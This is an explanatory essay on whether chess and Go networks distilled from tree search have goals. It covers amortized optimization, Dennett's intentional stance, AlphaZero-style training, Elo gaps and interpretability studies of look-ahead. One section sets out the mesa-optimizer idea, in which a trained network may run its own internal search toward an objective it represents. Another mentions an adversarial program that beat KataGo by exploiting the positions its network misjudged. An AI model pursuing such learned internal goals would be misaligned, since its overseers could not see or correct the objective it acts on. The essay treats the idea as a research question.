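# Amortized optimization and whether fast policies distilled from search have goals

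## Search, trained policies and the question of goals

Amortized optimization means training a function once to map each problem straight to a good solution, instead of solving each problem anew. Game-playing programs are the clearest examples. A strong chess engine searches for its move by generating candidate moves, working out what could follow each one, and comparing the results. Engineers can also train a neural network on the output of such a search until the network picks much the same moves without searching. These networks now play at the level of human masters, and they raise the old philosophical question of what it takes for a system to have a goal.

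Two chess programs could make the same move in every position even though one searches thousands of continuations before each move and the other runs a trained network once and plays the move it scores highest. Most people would say that the searching program wants to win, since it compares lines of play by how likely they are to end in a win. This raises the question of whether the faster program wants to win too.

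Real pairs come fairly close to this. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. That produced 15.3 billion scores and would have kept a single machine busy for about 8,864 days. They then trained networks to predict the scores. The finished network plays without search, though it does run once for each legal move. Other networks need only one run in all: Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, report that the network BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100 that way. ("Grandmaster-level" may be generous. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, settle for "master", because such labels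 rest on online blitz games and matches between engines.)

In practice, a search engine and a network trained to imitate it do choose different moves. A small network from the Stockfish project chose the engine's top move in 63% of test positions, and some of the misses were presumably moves of equal value. The training data also gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, so training did not favor a mate in three over a mate in five. The network sometimes switched between winning plans, and Ruoss and colleagues found that it could end up drawing or even losing a won game. The thought experiment removes all such differences, so any remaining disagreement is about the inner process.

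A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed so far to its next action. By stipulation, both programs have the same policy. A planner is a system that chooses each action at run time by generating options, predicting their outcomes and comparing them. Only the searching program is a planner. The fast program is an amortized policy, meaning a trained policy that acts without an explicit search at run time. It is also a distilled policy, because its makers trained it to imitate the output of a search. It chooses each move in a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output and takes the same amount of computation for an easy position as for a hard one.

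A lookup table, which stores a move for every position, would also play the same moves. Chess has more than 10^40 legal positions, too many for anyone to store. The trained networks are not lookup tables, because almost every new game soon reaches a position that no earlier game contained. In the Stockfish experiment, only 14.7% of the test positions, mostly from openings, had appeared in training, as had 1.33% of a separate set of puzzles.

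A utility function represents a goal formally by scoring outcomes or whole histories. For chess, it might give 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Goal attribution means explaining a system's behaviour by a utility function it supposedly pursues.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The two players illustrate a distinction that Beren Millidge draws in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer computes its best response afresh in each new situation, as a tree search does. An amortized optimizer learns a function from a dataset of problems and good solutions, then evaluates that function on new problems, generalizing from the solutions in the data.

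Millidge took the distinction from Bayesian statistics, where a common task is to find, for each data point, the probability distribution that best describes the hidden causes behind it. A statistician can run a new optimization for every data point, or she can train a network on many data points to output the distribution's parameters directly. The second approach is called amortized inference. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes very little, so the average computation per answer falls as the number of answers grows.

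Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, puts the general problem as

y*(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x),

where x is the situation, y a candidate solution and f the objective, a cost to make as small as possible. Amos writes about continuous problems, but the notation carries over to chess: x is the position, y a move, and f the chance of failing to win after it. A planner evaluates or estimates f for many values of y. A "fully amortized" model maps x to an answer and has no access to f once training is over. ("Semi-amortized" models do keep access to it, and typically use it to improve an answer step by step.) The savings can be enormous. In one image-modelling task, Amos reports, a trained network dealt with a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, where solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

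The two methods also fail for different reasons. A tree search needs only the rules of chess and computing time, and with unlimited time it would find the best move. An amortized player needs examples, perhaps millions of games, and extra computation only brings it closer to the best guess those examples support. Millidge argues that its performance far from the training data depends entirely on how well the network generalizes.

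Most real systems mix direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used trained networks to suggest moves and judge positions inside its tree search. Its successor, AlphaZero, also used the results of the search to train its network, as does Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games in which Leela's search had examined 600 positions per move. The trained network can choose a move from one evaluation. People also seem to mix the two, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and important enough. So "direct" and "amortized" are better used as labels for parts of a system than for kinds of mind. Knowing how a network was trained also doesn't establish what it computes internally. Millidge allows that a network trained to give amortized answers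 might learn to run a small search within its layers.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett first set out his account of belief and desire using the example of a chess computer. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict such a machine. From the physical stance, one traces its physical states forward by the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it works as designed and follows its program. Both are hopeless in practice against a good chess computer. An opponent can instead predict that the machine will make the most rational move, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the information it has about the position. This is the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires because doing so predicts it well.

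Dennett counts any system whose behaviour people can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, and does not require that it *really* have beliefs and desires inside. *Precis of the intentional stance*, Dennett's 1988 summary, includes the phrase "whatever its innards". The two chess players make the same moves, so a prediction about one succeeds exactly when the same prediction about the other does. The design stance is no easier to apply to the fast player either, since its "program" consists of many millions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand.

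But Dennett noticed that someone who predicts a move by working out the best one has to be able to find it, so a person who plays worse than the machine will often get it wrong. The description "it wants to win" is short, but deriving a particular move from it takes work.

### Why simplicity has to come in

Utility functions are also far too easy to find. Take any policy and call it π. Write h for a history, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and a for its next action. Now define

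U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy π receives 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can receive, so π is optimal for U. The construction works for any policy, including that of a chess champion, a program that always pushes its leftmost pawn, or a creature that only twitches, which is the example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. If having a goal meant only maximizing some utility function, every policy would have a goal.

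The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that a system can count as a utility maximizer without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the logic and proposes looking at the length of the explanation. The standard measure of length is description length, or K, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million characters that repeats 01 has a tiny K, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount.

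Measured this way, the all-purpose utility function no longer looks like an explanation. Anyone who has a program for U can recover π by trying each action and seeing which one scores 1. A program for U therefore cannot be much shorter than a program for π, so adding a goal does not simplify the description. For the twitching creature, "it twitches again" is shorter than the utility function. Without some limit of this kind, goal attribution cannot distinguish one system from another.

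Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) informally discuss a few cases in *Agents and Devices*. Newtonian physics directly predicts a falling stone's parabolic path, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves in AlphaGo is clearly better described by a goal, even with the tree search switched off. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal fits in one line, "it wants to win at the game of go".

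K does not depend on how long a program runs, and this matters a good deal for game players. A complete table of perfect chess moves is too large to store, yet its K is about as small as that of the rules of chess. A short program containing the rules could generate the table by searching from every position to the end of the game, though nobody could wait for it to finish. One remedy is to add a penalty for the steps a program takes to run.

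Orseau and colleagues have a more technical reason to consider a penalty on computing time. They compare two accounts of the same system, as an agent described by a utility function and as a device described by a direct map from inputs to outputs. Without a time penalty, the device's program can contain a general-purpose planner together with the goal. The planner adds only a fixed number of bits, so the agent account's advantage can never exceed that number. A time penalty makes including the planner much less attractive. But for the fast chess player, it is not obvious whose computation should count. Its own forward pass takes little time. Deriving its moves from the goal of winning would take an observer much longer, since the obvious way to do that is the search the network skips.

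### Possible verdicts on the fast player

One can say that the fast player has the goal of winning, just as the planner does. This is the natural reading of "whatever its innards", and of the remark by Orseau and colleagues that AlphaGo's network invites the intentional stance even though it is "entirely reactive". If goals are patterns in behaviour, then two players that behave the same way have the same goal, however they produce their moves.

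One can also deny that a distilled policy has any goal. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts from Dennett's anecdote about a programmer who said of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for beating the program, although nothing in the program stated this. Cummins imagines a version that contains the instruction to bring out the queen early, and argues that even this program would not believe it should. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band "follows" the rule of stretching when pulled. For Cummins, a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision by evidence. His argument concerns beliefs and rules, but it extends easily to goals. If nothing inside the network represents winning and helps to select the move, the network plays winning chess without aiming to win. Whether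 trained networks lack such a representation is an empirical question.

The goal might also belong to the training. Cummins says that in the queen example, the programmer held the belief. Similarly, Millidge says that for networks trained by reward, all the optimization happens during training, and afterwards the network repeats and generalizes what worked. On this view, the fast player is a product of goal-directed precomputation, meaning computation done before a system acts, and one can consistently say that the player itself has no goal. The view leaves open which part of the training has the goal. It could be the search that supplied the example moves, the procedure that adjusted the weights, or the engineers who wanted a strong chess program.

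Or the answer may depend on why someone is asking. Dennett thought the choice of stance was pragmatic. He matched the intentional stance to the machine's opponent, the design stance to someone redesigning it, and the physical stance to someone repairing it. An opponent of the fast player does well to assume that it is trying to win. But that assumption could mislead an engineer who wants to know what the player would do under different rules, because the engineer may need to know how it picks its moves. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an exposition of Dennett's position, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance predicts that system for a given observer.

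## How search is distilled into a network and how much strength survives

In the thought experiment, the fast player made exactly the same moves as the planner. Real distilled policies play worse than the searches they imitate, usually by several hundred rating points. The loss ranges from almost none in some kinds of position to a great deal in others. What the network learns from helps explain why.

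### Fitting one map to many problems

A planner solves y*(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x) afresh for each x. An amortized method picks a flexible function ŷ_θ, usually a neural network with weights θ, and looks for one setting of θ that does well across many problems. Amos distinguishes two ways of finding it. Regression starts from solved examples and adjusts the network until its answers resemble them:

min_θ E_x ‖y*(x) − ŷ_θ(x)‖²

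Here E_x is the average over problems. The alternative needs no solved examples, because it scores the network's own answers with the objective:

min_θ E_x f(ŷ_θ(x); x)

Distillation is regression on the output of a search. Its weakness, as Amos points out, is that the loss doesn't depend on the objective f, so two answers equally far from the solution count as equally bad even if one has a much worse value of f. Chess moves have no distances between them, so chess programs compare probabilities instead, but a similar problem remains. If a network gives the engine's best move a probability of 70%, its loss is the same whether the other 30% goes to a decent alternative or to a move that loses the queen.

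Richer training targets produce stronger networks. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of 9 million weights on three kinds of Stockfish output. Networks trained on only the best move solved 65.7% of test puzzles, those trained on the value of each position solved 77.5%, and those trained on the value of every legal move solved 83.3%. Much of that last group's advantage probably comes from having more training data, since a position has one best move but about 29 legal moves to score. A follow-up with equal amounts of data largely confirmed this.

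The loss from using the map instead of solving each case is the amortization gap:

G(θ) = E_x [ f(ŷ_θ(x); x) − f(y*(x); x) ]

The gap G cannot be negative, because y*(x) is by definition the best answer. If f is the chance of failing to win, G is the average winning chance the network loses per move. A network that picks a move with a 55% chance of winning over one with a 60% chance in half of all positions, and otherwise plays perfectly, has a gap of 2.5 percentage points.

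The term "amortization gap" comes from statistics. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) separates this gap, which arises because one shared function has to serve every data point, from the approximation gap, which arises when the permitted family of answers does not contain the right one. Chess has a comparable complication, because a network trained on 50-millisecond Stockfish scores can learn Stockfish's errors and add its own. Since nobody knows the best move in most positions, experiments compare the network with a strong search rather than with y*(x).

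In simulated robot control, *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) gave trained policies 50 extra steps of optimization at test time. The policies were close to optimal before the extra steps, although they sometimes missed the best action the optimizer could find.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training costs T, a search costs s per problem, and the network costs n per problem. After M problems, the planner has spent Ms and the amortized player has spent T + Mn. The two are equal at

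M* = T / (s − n).

Stockfish took about 765 million seconds to label the chess data of Ruoss and colleagues. Choosing one move by the same method takes about 1.45 seconds, assuming 29 legal moves at 50 milliseconds each. Even if training and running the network took no time, it would have to choose about 530 million moves to save as much time as the labelling took. That is about 13 million games at 40 moves per game.

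That figure is also the number of positions that Stockfish labelled. The two are related because if a search labels k problems, T is at least ks, so M* is at least k. A network that replaces the search that labelled its training problems must therefore answer at least as many problems as it was trained on before it saves anything.

The true figure for this network is higher, and there may be no break-even point. Ruoss and colleagues describe their models as impractically slow, and if running the network takes more computation than the search it replaces, no amount of use will make up for the computation spent on training. Amos similarly warns that learning an amortized model often takes more computation than solving the original problems. The calculation also holds only if both methods give equally good answers, which they don't in chess.

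### The AlphaGo Zero loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a system that builds its teacher and student together instead of using a finished engine as the teacher, as in the earlier examples. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned Go without human games. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi.

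A single network takes a position s and returns p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. These outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs simulations that each add one position to a tree of possible continuations. A simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a).

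Q is the average of the v estimates collected so far below that move. U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, writes it as

U(s, a) = 1.5 · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s) counts visits to the position and N(s, a) counts visits to the move. A move with a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits, in a position with 100, gets a bonus of 0.3. With 39 visits it would get 0.075. So the search begins with the moves that the network rates highly and relies more on what it has found as visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses the result to update Q for every move on the path.

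After its simulations (1,600 per move in the first AlphaGo Zero run), the program turns the visit counts into a list of move probabilities. This list also goes by the letter π:

π_a ∝ N(s, a)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly π favors the most visited move. The program draws each move from π until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Each position s in the game then yields a training example (s, π, z).

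Training adjusts the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the predicted result with the actual one. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third penalizes large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorizing its examples.

Suppose a position has two sensible moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The search finds a strong reply to the first move and visits that move 30 times and the second 70 times, so with τ = 1 the target is (0.3, 0.7). The second term of the loss starts at about 1.19 and falls to its minimum of 0.61 if the network learns to output 0.3 and 0.7. From then on, a single pass ranks the moves in the order that previously took a hundred simulations to find. The next search of that position also starts from the better ranking, so it can use its simulations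 to look further ahead. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because π usually picks much stronger moves than p does.

Each training example holds only the final visit shares and the result of the game. It leaves out the search tree, including the strong reply that changed the ranking. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela is trained in the same way, with the part of its network that proposes moves learning from visit counts at the root of the tree and the part that judges positions learning from final results.

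Thomas Anthony and colleagues described the general scheme in 2017 and called it expert iteration. A slow expert, such as a tree search, produces good moves. A fast apprentice learns to imitate them, then guides the expert's search to make it stronger. The Stockfish experiment stopped after the imitation step. Monroe and colleagues did too, training on games from a finished Leela run because generating games takes by far the most computation. In early tests, their networks reached almost the same strength whether the search that generated the games used an older convolutional network or a newer transformer, so the expert's strength seemed to matter far more than the kind of network it used.

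The loop can also make the network worse. To save computation, an earlier version of Braun's system left the ends of very long games out of its main training data and searched those positions less. The network then got too little practice at finishing won games. More games reached the move limit, and the program labelled them with estimates from a shallow search, which made the network worse still. At the worst point, 27–32% of games reached the limit, and more than a third of the training examples had such labels. Braun restored the endgames and added a full search at the move limit. The player recovered, although several other settings changed at the same time.

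Training has also become cheap. For Braun's final run, renting a machine with eight graphics cards for two and a half days cost $43.20, not counting earlier experiments. The system played 3.25 million games and stored about 209 million searched positions, or about 105 billion simulations if each search used 500. Replacing a 500-simulation search with one pass saves 499 evaluations, so by the formula above, the savings match the computation used in training after roughly 210 million moves, or 4 million games. But an AlphaZero-style planner also needs the trained network, so most of this computation is the same for both players, and the fast player's main disadvantage is that it plays less well without search.

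### Policies with no search to copy

Policy gradients produce an amortized policy without any planner to imitate. The program samples moves from its current policy, observes how things turn out, and raises the probability of moves that did better than expected. Formally, it increases

E[ A(s, a) · log π_θ(a | s) ],

where π_θ(a | s) is the policy's probability for move a in position s, and the advantage A(s, a) measures how much better than expected the move was. This is a version of Amos's second approach, scoring the network's own answers. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* notes that the method estimates a direction of improvement without ever computing a solution, often at the price of very noisy estimates. The original AlphaGo made its policy network this way. The network first copied human experts, then improved through policy gradients, and only afterwards became part of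 a tree search.

A policy gradient learns only from moves that the policy tries. Miłosz and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained BT4, the Leela network from the previous section, further by self-play without search. Such training could help because visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who won't search afterwards, and games played with search reach different positions from games played without it. After 2,000 training steps, their highest-rated version had gained only 16.6 ± 8.3 rating points. A closely related version, which had gained 11.7 points, corrected 1,595 of the 6,840 puzzle positions that BT4 got wrong, but none of the 390 in which BT4 gave the right move less than a 5% chance. A tree search that runs long enough will visit such a move, because the move's bonus U keeps growing while the search visits other moves.

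The same study shows that a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at whole games. A copy of BT4 trained directly on puzzle solutions improved from 93.9% to 96.8% on new puzzles, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Puzzles come from a narrow set of positions, and playing a whole game takes more than tactics.

### Playing strength with and without search

Chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Ratings from separate tournaments may use different zero points, so rating differences within one tournament are more informative than the ratings themselves.

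Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero after a longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games. In their tournament, each searching program had five seconds per move, while the raw network played its most probable move. The raw network reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The full system, with search, reached 5,185. Under the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap implies the raw network would win about one in 200,000 games against the full system. The tournament had far fewer games than that, so the win rate is an extrapolation, but the gap is clearly enormous.

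Ruoss and colleagues measured smaller gaps in chess in 2024. They played 400 games between each pair of programs, with varied openings, and gave the searching versions of AlphaZero and Leela 400 simulations per move. AlphaZero's policy network solved 56.1% of the test puzzles alone and 95.6% with search. Leela's solved 88.6% alone and 99.6% with search.

Braun's experiment shows most clearly how strength grows with search, because it tests a single network at five search budgets. At each budget, the network played 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish 13.

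| Player | Without search | With search | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 (5 seconds per move) | 2,130 | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 (400 simulations) | 693 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 (400 simulations) | 566 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Small AlphaZero-style network (chess) | 1,658 | 2,456 (100 simulations) | 798 | Braun |
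| The same network | 1,658 | 3,251 (100,000 simulations) | 1,593 | Braun |

The first 100 simulations account for half of the total gain in Braun's test. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 470 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 137. How much strength survives therefore depends on how long the planner is allowed to search.

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish scores reached an Elo rating of 2,299 in their tournament, 412 points below the 50-millisecond Stockfish that supplied those scores. It reached 2,895 against humans in fast games on Lichess. Many people quote the Lichess figure as proof of grandmaster play without search, but two details complicate that claim. When the network gave all of its top five moves a chance of winning above 99%, the program consulted Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, played Stockfish's choice among them, so that it would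 finish games it was already winning. And because the player compares the network's scores for every legal move, it is itself a very shallow planner.

Players that use a single pass per move show most clearly how much strength survives, and they have improved. Monroe and colleagues rated their 2026 network in a tournament on the same scale, with the older Stockfish-trained network fixed at 2,299. The new network scored 2,374 with one pass per move, using about 1/56 of the older player's computation. When it instead compared the positions after each legal move, it scored 2,466. One move of lookahead therefore added roughly 90 points, though these two versions also use different outputs of the network.

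Programs that search are still much stronger than single-pass players. Leela's 2,858 with 400 simulations comes from a different tournament, but the shared reference point suggests that an older network with a modest search remains several hundred points ahead of the best single-pass player. The top-ranked chess programs all use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026, which use yet another scale.

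Planners also use better networks, so better networks don't automatically close the gap. In single-pass play, Monroe and colleagues' network was 278 points stronger than an older Leela network of similar size. Replacing the older network with the new one inside the full engine added a little over 100 points. The search had evidently already been correcting many of the older network's mistakes.

### Trading training for search

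A designer can often achieve the same strength with either more training or more search. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, using ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen.

At the Hex rate, multiplying the training compute T by ten uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of the search compute s on every move. The extra training is therefore worthwhile if the player expects to make more than about 9.6 × T/s moves, the break-even point. This trade ends when the search is down to one evaluation. Going from 1,600 simulations to one would take about 530 times the training at the same rate, though there is no particular reason to expect Go to follow it.

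Jones also found that Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, with the same coefficient on boards of different sizes. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later findings of similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago, for network size as well as computation.

Braun's 2026 results show a similar trade-off between network size and search. Braun distilled the final network into a student with about 470,000 weights, less than a thirteenth as many as the original. The student reached 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, while the original reached 2,925 with only 1,000. The student therefore needed a hundred times as much search to reach roughly the same level, and the computation saved on each evaluation was modest by comparison.

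With language models, too, extra computation at run time can replace some training computation. One method is to sample many answers and check which is right. When checking takes a lot of work, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimates that this method can replace at most a 10-fold increase in training computation, and that doing so takes about 28 times as much computation at run time.

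Researchers have also tried to distill written reasoning, which is another way for a language model to use computation at run time. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained models on worked solutions and gradually deleted the steps until the models had to answer directly. GPT-2 Small, which is very small by current standards, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Ordinary training on the answers had failed beyond four digits. The same year, Ping Yu and colleagues had a model produce answers by several slow procedures and then trained it on the final answers alone. Some of the procedures transferred well, but step-by-step mathematical reasoning did not. The contrast suggests that how a model is trained matters, since Deng's models were trained on the intermediate steps before these were removed, while AlphaZero's network is never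 given the search tree.

### Where the gap is largest

Long forced sequences are the hardest for a single pass. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on positions with a forced checkmate, mostly from the collection assembled for *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. The network got credit only if it chose a correct move at every step.

| Length of forced mate | Solved by BT4 in single passes |
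|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, but this explains only part of the decline. To solve a mate in five, the network has to find the first move and then solve the remaining mate in four. Dividing 58.0 by 77.2 suggests that it finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives about 99% for the first move of a mate in two. These estimates are rough, because the positions that arise inside long puzzles may differ from those in the shorter sets, but they suggest that the network is much less reliable when checkmate is further away. By comparison, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move solved 99.8% of the general puzzle set used by Ruoss and colleagues.

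Someone who predicts the network's moves by assuming that it wants to win will almost always be right for short mates. For a mate in five, they will get the whole line right only a little more than half the time, and the errors follow a pattern that the goal alone does not explain.

In 71% of the puzzle positions that BT4 got wrong, the correct move was its second choice. That may be a large part of why even a short search helps so much, since a tree search looks at the network's leading moves first and in these positions only has to reverse the order of its top two.

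Ladders in Go require long calculation. One player chases a group of stones in a zigzag that can cross the whole board, and a single distant stone can decide the outcome. Human beginners learn ladders early because each step is simple. Silver and colleagues report, with some surprise, that AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than many subtler ideas.

Amos's general account of amortization fits these cases. Amortization works best when similar problems have similar solutions, and less well when a task demands exact answers. In chess or Go, moving one piece or stone can turn a winning sequence into a losing one. Amos suggests checking the network's answer and handing failures to a slower solver. This works well for equations, where a wrong answer is easy to detect, but detecting a bad chess move often requires search.

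Opponents can also deliberately look for positions where a network is weak. Ruoss and colleagues could not rule out that people who played their network repeatedly would learn to exploit it, since it nearly always repeats the same move in the same position. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it won more than 97% of its games even though KataGo was searching. It won by finding positions that KataGo's network badly misevaluated, and was not good at Go in general. KataGo's search did not prevent these losses because it used the same network to evaluate the final position in each line it considered. Search can correct a network's mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly.

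## Whether the trained network still searches internally

The thought experiment assumes that the fast player does no planning, but so far this means only that no search runs outside the network. Training might have produced a small search inside the forward pass, in which case the fast player would be a planner. Researchers have tested for internal search in game-playing networks by examining and altering their activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

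### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. In the paper's terms, the cap has a purpose, which is what someone optimized it to do, but no goal, which would be something it optimizes for.

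The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it finds also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer. They compare training to evolution, which produced plants that carry out inherited heuristics and humans who search for ways to get what they want.

Under this definition, a system's behavior cannot settle whether it is an optimizer. This is the opposite of Dennett's view, which applies to a system "whatever its innards". Hubinger and colleagues accept that a utility function can be fitted to anything, even a bottle cap, but they find this uninformative.

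They also offer a rough model of when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. Suppose that training can apply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, and that the task has N situations that each need a different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of its own search in each situation costs f(x), and training spreads the rest of its budget over the N situations. The best choice of x is

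x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ].

If P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², then x* = N/2 as long as the budget P covers f(x*). With 10 situations, the network does 5 bits of search in each, and training supplies another 997.5. With 100 situations, the network does 50 bits in each, and training supplies only 75. More varied tasks therefore favor internal search. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a simple reinforcement learner that played chess well would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally.

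### What a fixed number of layers allows

The main reason to doubt that the trained network still searches is that a forward pass has a fixed number of steps. The Leela network in most of these studies has 15 layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Fifteen layers cannot reproduce AlphaGo Zero's chain of 1,600 simulations, each of which depended on the earlier ones.

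This rules out a copy of AlphaGo Zero's search, but a smaller or differently organized search could still fit. Each layer does many computations in parallel. In Leela's network, each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares, and each head can link any of the 64 squares to any other. Such a network might follow several short lines of play at once. The doubt also assumes that search needs the loops and branches of tree-search programs, which nobody has shown. Feed-forward networks can compute such a wide range of functions that the question needs experiments.

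Recurrent networks are less constrained by this limit because they take their earlier activations as input and can continue a computation from one move to the next. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to make mesa-optimizers more likely.

### What an experiment can show

Claims that a network "plans" can rest on three quite different findings.

The weakest claim about internal search is *representation*, that the network's activations contain information about later moves. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the fact.

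*Causal use* means that the information affects the current move. To show this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the move changes accordingly.

*Comparison* is the most demanding, because the network would have to choose internally among several candidate plans by their predicted outcomes, as a planner does. Only comparison fully meets the definition of an optimizer. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "search" for this kind of comparison and use "plan" for any sequence of future actions.

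### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested Leela's policy network on positions where look-ahead seemed likely. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn separately, so the knight move is move 1 and the rook move is move 3.

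The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine what it stores on h4 while it is still choosing the knight move. Their probe identified the destination square of move 3 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

They then tested for causal use. For each puzzle they altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, choosing alterations that greatly changed the strong network's output but hardly affected the weak one's. They ran the network on the original board while overwriting the activations on one square with those from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. At layer 10, patching the landing square of move 3 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other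 square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of move 1, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Information about move 3 also has to reach the decision about move 1. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from move 3's landing square to move 1's. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

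Other heads follow the moves of a particular kind of piece. When move 3 was a rook move, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of its landing square. The network could still register the move but was worse at computing its consequences. In 60% of puzzles that continued beyond move 3, this kind of block lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5.

These results are good evidence of representation and causal use, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for comparison. Some details also fit poorly with a full search. Patching the landing square of move 2, the opponent's reply, had much less effect, even though whether a sacrifice works depends on the reply. The replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. The results were also weaker when moves 1 and 2 landed on different squares.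 The two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, but only 47% of the original collection.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found similar effects for move 5 and faint ones for move 7. The same layer-12 head helps carry information back from these later moves, but how much it matters depends on the pattern of landing squares and on whether checkmate is near.

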